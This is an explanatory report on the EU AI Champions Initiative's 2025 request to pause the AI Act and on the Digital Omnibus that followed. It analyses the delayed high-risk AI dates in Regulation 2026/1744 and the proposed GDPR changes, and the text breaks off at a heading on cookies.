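# The EU AI Champions Initiative and the Digital Omnibus of November 2025

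## The two-year pause that the companies asked for

The American investment firm General Catalyst leads the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies. On 3 July 2025 the coalition published an open letter asking the European Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. A clock-stop is a law that postpones obligations that have been enacted but do not yet apply. The Commission refused the next day, but on 19 November 2025 it proposed a postponement in the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also loosen data protection and other data rules.

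The companies got a shorter delay than they had asked for, and it covers only some of the rules they wanted delayed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the start of the rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months for one group of systems and by 12 months for another. It does not change the start date of the rules for general-purpose AI models. The companies' role in causing the delay is unproven, since technical standards were late and several governments and other lobby groups also wanted more time.

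### The law and its timetable

The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply at different times. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* gives the original timetable. Bans on certain practices applied from 2 February 2025. Duties for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, followed on 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for one group of high-risk systems on 2 August 2027.

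The Act subjects high-risk AI systems to duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. An Annex I system is a product under EU product law, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Medical devices are covered, so software that looks for tumours in scans can be an Annex I system. An Annex III system is high-risk because of its use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the fields concerned, so a program that ranks job applicants is an Annex III system. A system used in an Annex III field is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

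The Act states these duties in general terms, and harmonised standards turn them into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The European standardisation organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write the standards at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, the Commission requested standards in ten areas, including data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Once the Commission has reviewed a finished standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the matching requirement, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Using a standard is voluntary. A provider without one must still comply, but has to work out how from the Act's wording and risks getting it wrong. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* shows that the presumption can also cover GPAI models, though for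 these the Commission first turned to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no such presumption.

Changing any of the dates requires a new law. As the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* explains, the Commission proposes a text, the Parliament and the Council may each amend it, and it becomes law only if both agree on the same wording. The Commission cannot move a deadline by itself, but with few exceptions only the Commission can propose moving one, which is why the companies wrote to it.

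### The coalition behind the letter

General Catalyst presented the initiative in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and technology executives chaired by France and India. The firm's *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’ to Unlock Europe’s Full Potential* (2025) described more than 60 companies, from start-ups to established groups, that wanted to mobilise talent and capital, speed up the use of AI in existing industries and make European companies more competitive. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and leaders from 15 member states discussed the plan with participants at the summit.

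Lighter regulation was part of the programme from the first day. The launch text in Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’* includes the aim of "a drastically simplified AI regulatory framework". In its own statement, General Catalyst also called for harmonising technology laws and making data sharing easier. The July letter continued this position and added a request for a two-year pause.

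An investment figure of €150 billion over five years made headlines in February. Euronews (2025) described it as a plan by 20 corporations, firms and start-ups. In the launch text, however, more than 20 investors, including General Catalyst, Blackstone and KKR, only "stand ready" to spend the money once Europe has created a suitable framework for AI, and the sum includes funds they had already raised. Von der Leyen still treated it as a pledge, saying that EU money would "top up" what the companies had announced, as Fortune (2025) reported. Communications of the ACM's *Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap* later asked for details, but the initiative's spokeswoman gave none. The magazine also called the group "not an altogether European entity", since General Catalyst is from Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Blackstone and KKR are from New York.

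Membership grew quickly. The magazine counted about 70 companies, Silicon Canals reported more than 120 when the letter came out, and the initiative claims over 110 organisations on its website.

### What the letter asked for

The signatories addressed von der Leyen and three of her commissioners, Henna Virkkunen (technology), Stéphane Séjourné (industrial strategy) and Valdis Dombrovskis (the economy and simplifying EU law). They urged the Commission to propose a two-year pause "before key obligations enter into force". The pause would cover the duties for GPAI models, which were due to apply a month later, and those for high-risk systems, which they dated to August 2026.

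That date fits Annex III systems only. The letter does not mention the later start for Annex I systems, and it introduces high-risk systems with an "e.g.", so its exact reach is open to argument. The initiative itself, as Silicon Canals reported, spoke of high-risk duties beginning in August 2026 and 2027, which points to both groups. On that reading the request comes to this:

| Obligations for | Original start | Start after a two-year clock-stop |
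|---|---|---|
| GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 |

The signatories argued that a pause would give companies time for "reasonable implementation" and the EU time for "further simplification of the new rules". Extra time to implement the rules helps a company that knows what it will have to do, but simplification may change those duties, so a sensible company would wait before spending money on compliance. Somebody who accepted only the first reason could have agreed to a delay and left every duty in the Act as it was.

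The letter's second point went beyond timing. The Commission was already preparing a "digital omnibus", a single proposal amending several digital laws, and a wider review of the EU's digital rules. The companies wanted the two to show "a decisive pivot" towards more proportionate regulation that favours innovation. They said they had "developed detailed proposals" and were ready to work with the Commission on them, but the letter does not contain those proposals. The two-year postponement is its only demand precise enough to measure against a later law, because almost any loosening of any digital rule could count as a step towards the "pivot".

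According to Silicon Canals and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the companies want enforcement to wait until practical standards and guidance are in place. In the published letter, however, they cite the missing standards as a reason for delay but ask for a fixed period, regardless of when the standards arrive.

The GPAI half of the request would also have been hard to grant in time. The letter came only thirty days before 2 August 2025. The Commission would have had to draft a proposal, and Parliament and the Council would have had to agree on it, within those thirty days in the middle of summer.

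### Who signed

Reports from the first days differ on the number of signatories. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) cites the Financial Times's count of 44 chief executives. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* lists 46 heads of companies, forums and associations, and The Sun (Malaysia) reports 46 top executives. Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act* gives 49, and Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) gives 50. The initiative's website now lists 58 names.

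Six of the 58 signatories did not sign for a company. Five represent associations, such as the German Startup Association and the aerospace and defence body ASD, and the sixth, General Catalyst's head of Europe, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, signed for the initiative itself. Excluding such names could reduce a count of 50 to 44, but it would reduce 58 only to 52, and heise's count of 46 includes associations. Most likely, more people signed after publication, though the website does not date the signatures.

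The list covers much of European industry, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa, ASML, Philips, Siemens Energy, TotalEnergies, BNP Paribas, Axa, Carrefour and Publicis. The younger companies on it include Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which develop AI models and so had a direct interest in the August 2025 date. The high-risk rules mattered more to most of the others. Philips, for example, makes medical devices, BNP Paribas lends money, and Personio sells software for personnel departments. No large American technology company signed, which gave the letter some of its weight because, as heise noted, those companies had until then done most of the lobbying against the Act. However, more than 150 European managers had already objected in an appeal to legislators in 2023, before the Act was adopted.

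SAP, Volkswagen, Deutsche Telekom and Spotify are listed as founding partners in the launch text but did not sign the letter. Only about half of the roughly 70 founding partners signed, along with some two dozen others, so "the initiative asked" is shorthand for a request from this group. China Daily names Siemens as a signatory, but the name on the list is Christian Bruch of Siemens Energy, a separate company. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* reports that Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, refused to sign a letter asking for postponement because the proposal did not go far enough for him. He wanted different rules, and a pause alone would only have delayed the existing ones. The article attributes that letter to several companies including Google and Meta, neither of which is on the initiative's list, so it may well have been a different letter.

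### A clock-stop compared with other kinds of relief

Busch's objection depends on the difference between delaying a duty and removing or changing it, which the public debate often blurred. A clock-stop only moves the date on which a duty begins. Repeal would remove the duty, and the change of substance that Busch wanted would rewrite it.

A grace period is closer to a clock-stop. The duty begins on the planned date, but some or all of those it covers get extra time before they must comply or face enforcement. The AI Act had one from the start. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the rule that providers of GPAI models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For its existing models, a company like Mistral already had the two years that the letter requested, so the clock-stop would have helped it only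 with new ones. Quinn cites a Euronews report that the Commission was considering a further grace period for companies that signed the code of practice.

A longer pause also lets more high-risk systems stay outside the rules after it ends, because the Act applies to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council kept this rule when they moved the dates, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Under the original timetable, a hiring program first sold to private employers in October 2026 would have had to comply from its first day. With a later start date, it can stay outside the rules until it is substantially redesigned.

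### The argument for a pause and the reply from civil society

Set out as premises, the companies' case runs roughly as follows (the fourth is more implied than stated):

- The duties will begin before the standards, guidelines and code of practice that explain how to meet them exist.
- Without those tools companies cannot prepare sensibly.
- The resulting uncertainty, on top of overlapping EU laws, holds back both European AI developers and the industries that want to use AI.
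- The EU intends to simplify the rules anyway, so companies would be preparing for duties that are about to change.
- Therefore the EU should postpone the duties by two years and simplify them in the meantime.

On 9 July 2025, five days after the Commission's refusal, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) argued against any delay. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups. The letter was signed by 43 organisations and nine individuals, including Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC, the European public service unions, and legal scholars such as Mireille Hildebrandt and Karen Yeung. They were concerned about the wider pressure for a "stop the clock", including in Council meetings that June, and did not mention the companies' letter by name.

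The tools were late. The code of practice was due in May 2025 and was still missing on 3 July, and the standards were further behind. The EDRi letter accepts this but argues that industry is mainly responsible for the delay in standardisation and should not benefit from it. If late standards lead to a postponement, companies with experts on the drafting committees do have less reason to hurry. But the letter offers little evidence that industry slowed the work down on purpose, and its argument does not apply to small software firms that had no seat on a committee and would face the same duties with no standard to follow.

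The second premise, in the form the companies' argument requires, is too strong. A missing standard makes compliance more expensive and less certain, but not impossible. When the European Parliament and Council amended the Act, they similarly wrote that the delays had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Any pause would also have left some of the uncertainty in place. Anna-Lena Kempf, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, pointed out that all new laws start without court decisions or administrative orders to guide their interpretation. Courts and regulators would produce few of either during two years in which the rules did not apply.

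The companies' letter says that the rules put Europe's AI ambitions at risk, but it gives no figures for economic harm. The civil society groups complained that the whole simplification agenda lacked "credible evidence" that deregulation was necessary or would work, and they asked for an impact assessment and a public consultation before any change. This seems a fair demand to make of people who want to suspend an enacted law. The groups did not quantify the harm of a delay either, which is that people whom software sorts in hiring, lending or policing would wait two more years for the Act's safeguards.

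The companies and the groups disagree about what makes the law uncertain. The companies blame the rules, which they call "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex". The groups answered that reopening a law after years of negotiation itself destroys certainty, and they cited the EU's first omnibus, on corporate sustainability. They wrote that the proposal had weakened the laws it was meant to simplify and had led the European Ombudsman to open an inquiry into the procedure. Their point somewhat weakens the fourth premise in particular, since companies doubted that the rules would last partly because the Commission had announced that it would revise them. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, took a position in between. IAPP heard him say that a delay was acceptable, but that a long one could rob the law of "the momentum it needs to work".

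The companies' strongest case was for postponing the high-risk rules until there were standards to follow. Their case for a full two-year pause was weaker. Their case for delaying the rules on GPAI models was weakest, because their specific complaint in the letter was that the code of practice was missing, and the Commission was promising it within days.

### The refusal of 4 July 2025

The Commission rejected the companies' request before its critics on the other side had written. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), a Bloomberg journalist asked when the Commission would decide whether to stop the clock. The spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". He said there was "very little we can do about it" because Parliament and Council, the co-legislators, had adopted the text that set the deadlines,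 and the Commission was obliged to enforce it.

Regnier's reason is a sound answer to a request for a grace period, since the Commission has no general power to suspend a law. But the companies had asked the Commission to propose a change in the deadlines, which the treaties empower it to do, and the reason does not answer that request. It also left the Commission free to make such a proposal later.

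His other remarks left room for a pause. He said that the Commission took the concerns of industry and member states very seriously, that the starting date of the code of practice was open to discussion and that a simplification omnibus was coming later in the year. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) records that in June the Commission had said it was open to a pause if the compliance tools were not ready in time. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was refusing a general grace period "at this stage". Another spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that "all options remain open" for the omnibus.

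Virkkunen had told Politico the same week that the Commission would decide in August whether to delay the high-risk rules, depending on the state of the standards. A reporter at the briefing asked Regnier twice whether that decision was still coming. He said that the standards would be ready when they were ready, and he did not withdraw Virkkunen's announcement.

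## The delay that the Commission proposed and the one that became law

In July 2025 Virkkunen had tied any postponement of the high-risk rules to the state of the standards, and the AI omnibus of 19 November 2025 did the same. The Commission proposed a conditional delay rather than a fixed pause. The rules would start a set number of months after it confirmed that companies had enough support to comply, and no later than a backstop date. Parliament and the Council kept the backstop dates and dropped the rest of the mechanism.

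### How the proposed mechanism worked

The full proposal is in Riigikantselei's *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), a file in which the Estonian Government Office passed it to ministries for comment. Recital 22, one of the numbered reasons at the front of the text, explains the mechanism, and an amended Article 113 contains the rule itself. It has four steps:

1. The Commission adopts a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" are available. These may include harmonised standards, Commission guidelines and common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing.
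2. Six months after the decision, the high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems.
3. Twelve months after the decision, they apply to Annex I systems.
4. If the Commission has not decided, or decides too late for these periods to end in time, the rules apply anyway on the backstop dates: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Each group of systems would therefore have had the earlier of two dates, as these examples show:

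| Date of the Commission's decision | Annex III rules start | Annex I rules start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

A decision on 1 September 2027 would not have changed either date, because the six-month period would have ended on 1 March 2028 and the twelve-month period on 1 September 2028, both after their backstops. To bring the rules forward, the Commission would have had to decide before 2 June 2027 for Annex III systems and before 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems.

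The backstops also cap the delay. Annex III rules were due on 2 August 2026, so they could start at most 16 months late, on 2 December 2027. Annex I rules were due on 2 August 2027 and could start at most 12 months late. The delay could have been much shorter. If the mechanism had become law on 27 July 2026, when the final regulation entered into force, and the Commission had taken its decision the same day, Annex III rules would have started on 27 January 2027, a little under six months late, and Annex I rules would not have been delayed.

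### Why the Commission wanted more time

In recital 22, the Commission gave two reasons for the proposed delay: standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and so was the setup of the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the Act. It argued that these problems would raise the cost of compliance so much that the original date was no longer justified. Two days after publishing the proposal, it repeated both reasons to member states in a slide presentation, *Digital Omnibus* (European Commission, 2025), explaining that late standards cause legal uncertainty and that the delay in setting up authorities makes it harder to prepare.

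The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standardisation organisations missed two deadlines for them, in April and August 2025. But the Commission itself was responsible for some of the missing support. Its proposal lists a dozen sets of guidelines still in preparation, including those on which systems count as high-risk and on how to meet the high-risk requirements. A company waiting to learn whether its product was high-risk was therefore waiting for the Commission rather than the standardisation organisations.

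For some products, a lack of assessors is a bigger problem than a lack of standards. If a medical device needs an outside assessment, its maker cannot sell it until an approved body has assessed it, and the Commission warned in its slides that there would be too few of these bodies when the rules started. But the proposal separately allowed bodies already approved under product law to assess AI systems too, provided they applied for approval under the AI Act within 18 months. If this works, the shortage is a weak reason to move the dates as well.

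### The savings estimate and the missing impact assessment

The Commission estimated that the AI omnibus could save €297.2 to 433.2 million. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, breaks down a slightly different total of up to €429.5 million a year. The largest part, €222.75 million, comes from ending companies' duty to train their staff in AI. The later dates for high-risk rules account for €68 to 204 million, and relief for mid-sized firms accounts for €2.5 million.

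The much-debated postponement accounts for between a quarter and a half of the expected savings. Even that share is too high, because a company that has to document its hiring software in 2027 instead of 2026 still has to pay for the documentation. It saves the full cost only if its system falls outside the rules altogether. The largest saving was expected to come from abolishing the training duty, but Parliament and the Council kept a weaker version of it, so the estimate is also a poor guide to the law that passed.

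The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares different ways of reaching a goal. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and wrote that there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare. It instead published a staff working document with its reasoning and cost estimates, and pointed to its consultations, including a call for evidence that drew 513 responses.

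Niestadt compares this explanation with the EU's own rules. The Commission's guidelines require an impact assessment whenever it can choose between policy options, and under an agreement between the three institutions, initiatives in the Commission's work programme should have one "as a general rule". In September 2025 Parliament had asked for an assessment of every legislative proposal. Niestadt also describes the consultations as quite brief.

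The debate that followed showed that there were in fact options to compare. The Commission could have proposed fixed dates, a longer or shorter transition after its decision, or a delay only for systems whose standards were missing. Lobby groups asked for the first two within months, and Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. Lack of time would have been a better excuse, because a full assessment might have used up the months left before August 2026, but the Commission did not rely on it when explaining why it had not done one.

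An assessment would also have had to consider the effect on people subject to high-risk systems. The Commission expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the proposal did not change the list of regulated systems or the substance of the requirements. That reasoning holds once the rules apply, but during the delay a rejected job applicant or borrower lacks the protection that the Act promised for August 2026.

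### Objections to the mechanism

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, thought the delay necessary but, as Niestadt reports, asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 instead of flexible ones. Under the flexible dates, a company selling hiring software would not have known at the start of 2027 whether the rules would apply to it that summer or in December, so it would have had to plan for the earlier date. But every company would have had at least six months' notice and would have known the latest possible date.

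SMEunited, which represents smaller firms, by contrast wanted the start of the rules to depend on standards and official guidance, because its members have to be able to rely on them. Two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, asked for a full year after the standards were in place. The difference between large and small firms probably comes from resources. A large company can pay lawyers to interpret the Act and mostly needs a date to work towards, but a date without a standard hardly helps a small software firm.

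Another difficulty was how much discretion the mechanism gave the Commission. The proposal did not define "adequate", and it listed possible support measures only as examples. Because the Commission writes the guidelines and adopts the common specifications, it could have declared the support adequate before any standard was finished. It could also have delayed the decision, for good reasons or under pressure from companies. The backstops limited the harm from delay but did not protect against a premature decision, which would have given small firms six months to comply with rules they still could not interpret.

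Consumer and digital rights groups objected to any delay. In the call for evidence, NGOs and citizens disputed that the timetable needed changing. BEUC later criticised the postponement, and so did Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. These last two groups, which study lobbying, called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". The argument for delay is that duties protect few people until someone has explained how to meet them and an authority is ready to enforce them. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE considered the longer timetable reasonable, and the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, supported linking the dates to the standards.

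This reply is a convincing reason for delay only while the standards and authorities are missing. The Commission's mechanism therefore had an advantage over a fixed date, because it could have ended the delay once support was ready.

The most lasting effect of a delay comes from the exemption for systems already on the market, which the Commission proposed to read broadly. Under recital 21 of the proposal, a provider has to place only one unit of a given type and model on the market before the start date. It can then keep selling units without extra duties or certification as long as the design stays the same. A bank's supplier could sell the first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and the thousandth in 2031, and neither would have to meet the high-risk requirements.

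Because a significant redesign makes the whole Act apply, the exemption gives providers a reason to keep their changes just below the level that counts as significant. Defenders of the exemption can answer that few software companies leave a product alone for years, which limits the problem but does not remove it. Parliament and the Council adopted the Commission's reading almost word for word. The fixed dates they chose make the exemption easier to exploit, because providers now know years ahead on which day it closes.

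### How fixed dates replaced the mechanism

On 13 March 2026 the Council agreed a position that favoured fixed dates. Two parliamentary committees also backed fixed dates on 18 March, by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the full Parliament did the same on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Its members wanted fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the press release reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

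The two sides agreed on the dates, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they could not agree on how to treat Annex I products by late April, when they had hoped to finish. They reached a deal on 7 May and, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, meant to adopt it before 2 August 2026, when the existing high-risk rules would otherwise have started.

Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Opposition had barely grown since March, but about 150 votes had moved from support to abstention. The Council adopted the text on 29 June, and the two institutions signed it on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July as the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation entered into force three days later, on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules were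 originally due to start.

Recital 40 of the signed text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), repeats the Commission's reasons for a delay almost unchanged. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, with no need for a Commission decision. The proposal would have delayed the rules until the standards were ready, at least up to a point. Under the signed text, the standards have to be ready by the fixed dates, and the recital calls on the Commission to have support in place "in due time".

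The articles set some binding deadlines, which a recital alone cannot do. For example, the Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how makers of Annex I products can combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product law. The Commission has no comparable way to make the standardisation organisations finish on time.

The new dates are the backstops from the Commission's proposal, so Parliament and the Council gave every company the longest delay that the proposal would have allowed. If the Commission had confirmed adequate support on 1 March 2027, its proposed mechanism would have started the Annex III rules three months earlier than the enacted law does, and the Annex I rules five months earlier. Companies gained certainty without giving anything up, since the backstops would have bound them anyway. The people whom these systems assess lost the chance of an earlier start.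 The value of that chance depends on how soon the standards would have been ready, and their record so far suggests it was small.

### The other changes to the AI Act

On most other points Parliament and the Council loosened the Act less than the Commission had wanted. The Commission proposed to replace companies' duty to ensure AI literacy among their staff with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage it. The enacted law still requires companies to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee any particular level. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that operate in an Annex III field but that they consider not to be high-risk. The law keeps this requirement but shortens the form. Firms that have just outgrown the EU's definition of small and medium-sized enterprises get simpler documentation and lower caps on most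 fines, largely as proposed. The AI Office, the Commission's own supervisory body, becomes the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a GPAI model from the same company, and of those in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission had proposed this too, but the legislators also covered systems built on a model from another company in the same group, added exceptions for national authorities and wrote the Office's powers to inspect and fine into the law. They also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission had proposed neither ban, and both have been in force since 2 December 2026. Providers of generative AI already on the market got four extra months to label its output, instead of the six the Commission had proposed. Both the proposal and the law allow wider use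 of sensitive personal data to detect bias.

### Whether the law only bought time

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the new law missed the chance to repair the Act, which she thinks overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". The legal site datenrecht.ch, in *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*, similarly writes that the law mainly grants a delay and brings less relief than expected in other areas.

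This is close to the truth for Annex III systems. From December 2027 the provider of a hiring program will have much the same duties as it would have had in August 2026. The description fits Annex I products less well. The law narrows the definition of a safety component, so software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger somebody. It also moves AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and into machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. Where other product laws already protect people equally well, the Commission can limit the AI Act's duties, provided that overall protection does not fall. Several business organisations had asked in March 2026 for sectoral laws to take over the AI requirements for their products, and the machinery makers got roughly that.

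The delay does not help if the Act's duties are themselves too heavy, as Raposo believes, because they will be just as heavy in December 2027. It is the right remedy if the problem was that nobody had yet explained how to meet them. In that case, rewriting the duties would have made things worse, because the standards committees would have had to redo parts of their work. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found industry calling the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow and digital rights groups saying it went too far.

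Even on the more favourable view, the extra time helps only if the standards are ready before the high-risk rules start in December 2027. If they are not, companies will be able to repeat the case for a delay that they made in July 2025.

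## The data protection and data rules changed in the same package

The companies' July letter also asked for simpler digital rules beyond the AI Act. The data omnibus, the second law in the Commission's package, covers many of those rules. It would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the rules on cookies, data sharing and cybersecurity reports. Unlike the AI omnibus, it is still a proposal.

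### Why the data omnibus is a separate law

The data omnibus is numbered COM(2025) 837 (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025), and the AI omnibus is COM(2025) 836. The two are easy to mix up because the staff working document accompanying the data proposal is also numbered 836.

Timing is the most likely reason for the split. In its slides for member states, the European Commission separated changes to rules that already apply from changes to rules that are still taking effect. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so changes to it were not urgent, but the AI omnibus had to become law before the high-risk rules started. By October 2026, Parliament and the Council had not begun negotiating the data text (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). If both sets of changes had been in a single law, the delay for high-risk AI would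 probably have come too late.

The Commission expects the data omnibus to save at least €5 billion by 2029. It bases this on savings of at least €1 billion a year for three years and another €1 billion in one-off savings. These add up to €4 billion, so the total depends on savings above the stated minimum. As with the AI omnibus, and for the same stated reason, the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment.

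### Which data counts as personal

The GDPR protects only personal data, so the definition in Article 4 determines what information its other rules cover. Personal data is currently any information about a person whom somebody could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. The Commission wants to apply this test to each holder separately. Information would not be personal for a company that has no realistic way to identify the person, even if somebody else could.

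Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to a software company. The records would remain personal data for the hospital. If the software company could not realistically find out who the patients were, the GDPR would in principle not apply to what it did with the records.

The Commission says it is clarifying the law in line with a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. According to Rijo, the court held that such coded data is not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person". The privacy organisation noyb and EDRi object that the change turns a universal rule into a subjective one. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, adds that a company could sell the data to a broker able to identify people. The EU's data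 protection authorities also opposed the change in a joint opinion. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that one of them, the European Data Protection Supervisor Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

The proposal partly addresses the point about brokers, because the data becomes personal again for any buyer who can identify people, and a broker who can do so would have to obey the GDPR. But the seller would not, and a patient would have to find out that the broker existed before she could ask it to delete anything. The court found that coded data need not be personal for everyone, but that does not settle whether the seller should be free of duties.

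### Access requests and automated decisions

Anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. Under Article 12, the organisation may refuse or charge a fee if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission would also let it do so when people abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The Commission's examples are people who provoke a refusal in order to claim compensation, and people who offer to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. Organisations could also treat a request as excessive if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was.

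The proposed wording covers far more than the Commission's examples. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl point to Uber and Ola drivers who lost their work through automated decisions and won a court case in 2023 over access to their data. Ola had argued that the drivers' requests were an abuse. That argument would be much stronger under the new text, because a driver who wants evidence against a dismissal has a purpose other than data protection. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study also concluded that the proposal weakens workers' data rights. The Commission could have addressed its examples by limiting the exception to requests made in bad faith.

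Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A company may use them only in certain cases, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. The Commission's proposal would keep the contract condition but specify that a decision can meet it even if a human could have made the decision. If an online lender's software rejects an applicant today, she can argue that automation was unnecessary because an employee could have assessed her, but that argument would fail under the proposal.

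The Commission justifies the change by saying that companies do not know when the law allows automated decisions. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reply that it turns a general prohibition into a system of permission and could undermine a 2023 Court of Justice ruling on credit scores. They overstate the change when they write that a company could automate whenever it thinks this "necessary", since courts and authorities could still check. But the necessity test would have little force if it no longer mattered whether a human could make the decision instead.

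### Training AI on personal data

The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, such as consent or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows a company to use data without consent unless the rights and interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. The proposed Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. A social network could then train a chatbot on its users' posts without asking them first, but it would still have to weigh their interests, tell them what it was doing and give them an unconditional right to object.

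The Commission says that developers lack clarity about whether they can use this basis, and that all the GDPR's other conditions would continue to apply. On that account, the article would clarify the law without changing it much. Critics object that people would have to opt out instead of being asked. They also warn that AI systems can reproduce personal data or invent false claims about people. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cite a journalist who had reported on child abuse trials and was falsely described as an abuser by a Microsoft chatbot. The right to object can protect users of a social network, who can receive a notice, but it does little for people whose names a developer has copied from an unrelated website.

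Article 9 prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexuality, with limited exceptions. A developer who collects large amounts of text from the internet will almost inevitably pick some up. The Commission proposes an exception for sensitive data collected unintentionally in this way. The developer would have to try to keep such data out of the training set and delete any it found. If a model had already memorised, for example, a forum post in which a named woman describes her illness, and removing it would mean re-engineering the model, the developer could leave it there but would have to stop it from appearing in the model's output.

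Some exception of this kind seems reasonable, because no filter catches everything. The weak point is the phrase "disproportionate effort", because the developer is the first to judge what is disproportionate. The larger and more expensive the model, the easier it is to argue that removal would cost too much.

The leftovers exception does not cover developers who need sensitive data for their purpose. Article 4a of the AI omnibus covers one such purpose, finding and correcting bias. The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for this. The Commission proposed extending the permission, with safeguards, to providers and users of all AI systems and models, and Parliament and the Council kept a permission wider than the original in the enacted law. For example, the maker of an ordinary dictation app could use data on speakers' ethnic origin to check whether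 the app transcribes some groups less accurately than others.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl object that statistical corrections for bias often fail and give companies a reason to collect more sensitive data. This is a better argument against relying on the corrections than against looking for bias, since the app's maker cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them.

### Cookies

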